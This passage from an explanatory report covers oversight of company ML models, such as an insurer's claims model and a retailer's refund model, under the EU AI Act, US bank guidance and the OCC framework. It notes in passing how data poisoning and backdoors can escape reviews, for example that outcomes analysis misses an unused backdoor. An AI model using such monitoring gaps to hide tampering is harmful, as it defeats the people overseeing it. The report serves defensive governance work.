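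If the team has to cut further, it should keep the snapshots, the label sources and the log. It can hire a tester or write an incident plan later, but it can't go back and record who supplied the labels for a model it has already trained.

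## Who must approve and check a model

In a team of three, the person who trains an insurer's claims model may also release it. Nobody outside the team can refuse a release, so the insurer has no formal oversight of the model. Formal oversight requires an outside reviewer and a procedure that the team can't skip.

### How a review can fail at each step

| Part of the process | Purpose | How it can exist on paper and still fail |
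|---|---|---|
| Model register | Shows which models are in use, who owns them and what they learned from | It lists only the models that teams reported, so a prototype that went into use is missing |
| Risk tier | Decides how much review a model gets | The team picks its own tier and calls the model "decision support", although clerks accept nearly all its decisions |
| Independent reviewer | Looks for what the team overlooked | The reviewer works for the manager who promised the launch date |
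| Required evidence | Lets the reviewer check the team's claims | The reviewer gets an accuracy figure but not the failed attack tests |
| Power to stop release | Makes an objection count | A director overrules every objection |
| Date for renewed review | Catches changes after approval | The next review is a year away, but the model retrains every month |

A model's tier should depend on how much harm a wrong answer can do, not on how advanced the model is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, took this approach in a framework it gave its examiners in November 2026. The law firm Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four example tiers. In the lowest, a person controls the system, which exposes no customer or financial data. In the highest, the system has significant autonomy and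 can affect customers or money. The OCC wrote these tiers for generative AI and agents, but they also suit a classifier. The insurer's model belongs near the top because clerks only glance at the documents before they pay.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the reviewer's work "effective challenge". Reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. A data scientist from another department may lack that influence, while a senior risk officer may not know how to look for a backdoor. The insurer could have them review the model together.

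Reviewers also need time and access to the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that model providers must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An insurer's reviewer with two days and no copy of the model can do little more than check that the documents are complete.

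Exceptions make it easy to avoid a review. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a model before its first use, but accepts that an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. To keep a temporary exception from lasting for years, the insurer could also give each one an expiry date, after which claims go back to the simple rule unless the reviewer has approved the model.

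Approval also has to account for later changes to the model. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications change how it behaves. The insurer could require new approval for any update large enough to trigger its full tests.

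### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text, which requires providers to take measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

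Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The retailer's refund model has this kind of feedback loop, although the article describes the problem as bias rather than as something a fraudster might exploit.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 sets no pass mark, so two companies could accept attack success rates of 1% and 10% for similar systems and both call their security appropriate.

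Technical standards should make the duty more specific, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems because the Act bases its duties on the danger a system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. A system can count as high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as part of a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A model whose failure would only lose its owner money usually fits neither description.

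The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in service before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
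| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The rule for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A private employer could start using a recruitment model in November 2027 and keep it outside Article 15 as long as its design stays much the same. If monthly retraining doesn't count as a significant change in design, the Act would never apply to the model, even if an attacker poisoned it through its updates.

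Even where the Act applies, it does not always require an outside review. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that the provider must assess the system before putting it into service, or have an officially designated outside body do so. Of the uses in Annex III, the Omnibus lists only biometric systems as ones these bodies can be designated to assess, so a company that builds a recruitment or credit model will generally assess it itself. A company can also become a provider without training a model, for instance by using a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs.

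### Models that no AI-specific security rule reaches

Article 15 doesn't apply to the insurer's claims model. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not car insurance. The law firm William Fry notes that even in life and health insurance, a system used only for claims management doesn't count as high-risk.

The retailer's refund model is also outside the high-risk category. An analysis on Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud. The retailer's credit-limit model would probably be high-risk because it assesses customers' creditworthiness. Poisoned data in the shared claims table could damage both models, but the Act would require the retailer to protect only the credit-limit model.

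Spam filters, sales forecasts and internal document assistants are usually in the same position as the refund model. A company that runs a chatbot under its own brand does have some duties under the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the company has had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. This disclosure does not prevent prompt injection.

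More general laws may still apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it require organisations to protect personal data with security that suits the risk. This duty clearly covers the theft of a training table of customers' claims, but less clearly covers planted claims that contain only the garage's own details and cost only the insurer money.

EU insurers and banks must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required them to manage risks to their computer systems and report major incidents. Another EU law, NIS2, imposes security duties mainly on medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport and health, so an ordinary retailer may be exempt. These laws cover computer systems in general, so a company has to work out for itself that it must protect a model's training data too.

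The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, and the code's 13 principles became the basis of the ETSI standard. The government can't fine a company simply for ignoring the code, but a customer can require the company to follow it as part of a contract.

### Bank guidance in the United States

For 15 years, the best-known American guidance on overseeing models was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve to bank supervisors. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which describes effective challenge and also covers model registers, validation, monitoring and products from outside suppliers.

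Under the new guidance, which isn't binding, regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI from it.

The OCC's November framework covers those excluded systems and includes defences against prompt injection. It doesn't create new requirements either. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, notes in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) that departing from the framework is not in itself grounds for a formal finding against a bank.

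Banks may feel more pressure than these documents imply. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites unnamed sources who said that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas and show controls such as "kill switches". An opinion article in American Banker notes that the US Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was issued as guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge language models.

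A bank could follow the new guidance carefully and still miss an attack. One recommended check, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what happened later. An unused backdoor doesn't affect that comparison, and a fraud the bank never discovers counts as a correct approval.

### What an independent reviewer adds

A second person reduces the risk of missing a weakness only if they don't make the same mistakes as the first:

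$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{team misses})\times P(\text{reviewer misses}\mid\text{team misses})$$

If the team's tests miss 30% of serious weaknesses and a reviewer independently misses 30%, 9% will get through both checks. But a reviewer who only reruns the team's tests will mostly miss the same weaknesses, so close to 30% will still get through.

The reviewer should therefore have a different role from the people who built the system. A fraud investigator, for example, would probably have objected to the insurer's first plan to train on clerks' payments. A team under deadline has less reason to look for such problems, since finding one delays its own release.

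If reviewers miss a poisoned table, staff can still use a model register to quickly find every model trained on it, including any that former employees built.

### Delay, paperwork and scarce reviewers

The insurer expected its model to save £60,000 a month before losses from attacks, so a six-week review would cost about £83,000 in delayed savings. Suppose the review might find a weakness as costly as the backdoor in the insurer's ranking, which loses £14,250 a month. If the weakness would otherwise last two years, finding it would save £342,000. Ignoring the reviewer's pay, the review is worthwhile if the chance of finding such a weakness is more than about one in four. For a one-week review, the chance need only be more than about one in 25.

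Slow approval can also weaken security. If every new version needs six weeks of approval, the insurer can't quickly replace a poisoned model. Staff should therefore be able to stop a model or restore an approved version without waiting for a review. New defensive tools need testing too. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examiners could allow controlled experiments. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the bank regulators to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

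Checklists can push teams to produce documents instead of more resistant models. If a form only has a box for whether the team ran an attack test, a team that broke its own model in 40% of attempts can truthfully tick it. Teams should have to report the result and compare it with a pass mark they agreed beforehand. Approval records also need checking. A reviewer who has approved all 200 models they received may work with excellent teams, but may also be approving models without reviewing them properly.

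Few people know both machine learning and security well enough to do this work. If each review takes ten working days, one reviewer can complete about 22 a year. A company with 60 models would need nearly three reviewers to check every model annually, but one would be enough if only 15 models were in the top tier and the rest went through automatic tests and a short form. Because the tier determines whether a model gets a full review, it is important that teams don't choose their own.

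Staff may also avoid a slow approval process by using unapproved tools. An employee who must wait six weeks for a document assistant can open a consumer chatbot in a minute. IBM's figures show that shadow AI incidents are common among breached organisations, but not whether slow approvals caused them. A company could find out by asking staff why they used an unapproved tool, ideally without punishing those who answer. A list of approved tools for low-risk work would remove one likely reason, the wait for approval.

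### Measuring whether reviews work

None of the surveys, laws or guidance discussed so far isolates the effect of release reviews on attacks. The US bank agencies base their revised guidance on supervisory experience and industry feedback, which are reasonable grounds for advice but don't show how many attacks validation prevents.

A large company could test its reviewers by giving them models with planted faults, such as a backdoor or a mislabelled data source. If they found 12 of 20 faults, their true detection rate would probably be between 36% and 81%. Even that rough estimate would be more useful than the number of completed forms. The company would have to keep the faulty models out of real use. It would also have to include some clean models, because otherwise reviewers could score well by rejecting everything.

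A company could also test whether reviews make its models harder to attack. Suppose it has 40 models waiting for their first review and chooses 20 at random to go first. Once the teams have fixed what the reviewers found, testers who don't know which models were reviewed attack all 40. If they break 16 of the unreviewed models and eight of the reviewed ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance. A result of 12 against eight could easily be chance, and detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 100 models in each group. Few companies have that many, so several would have to pool their results.
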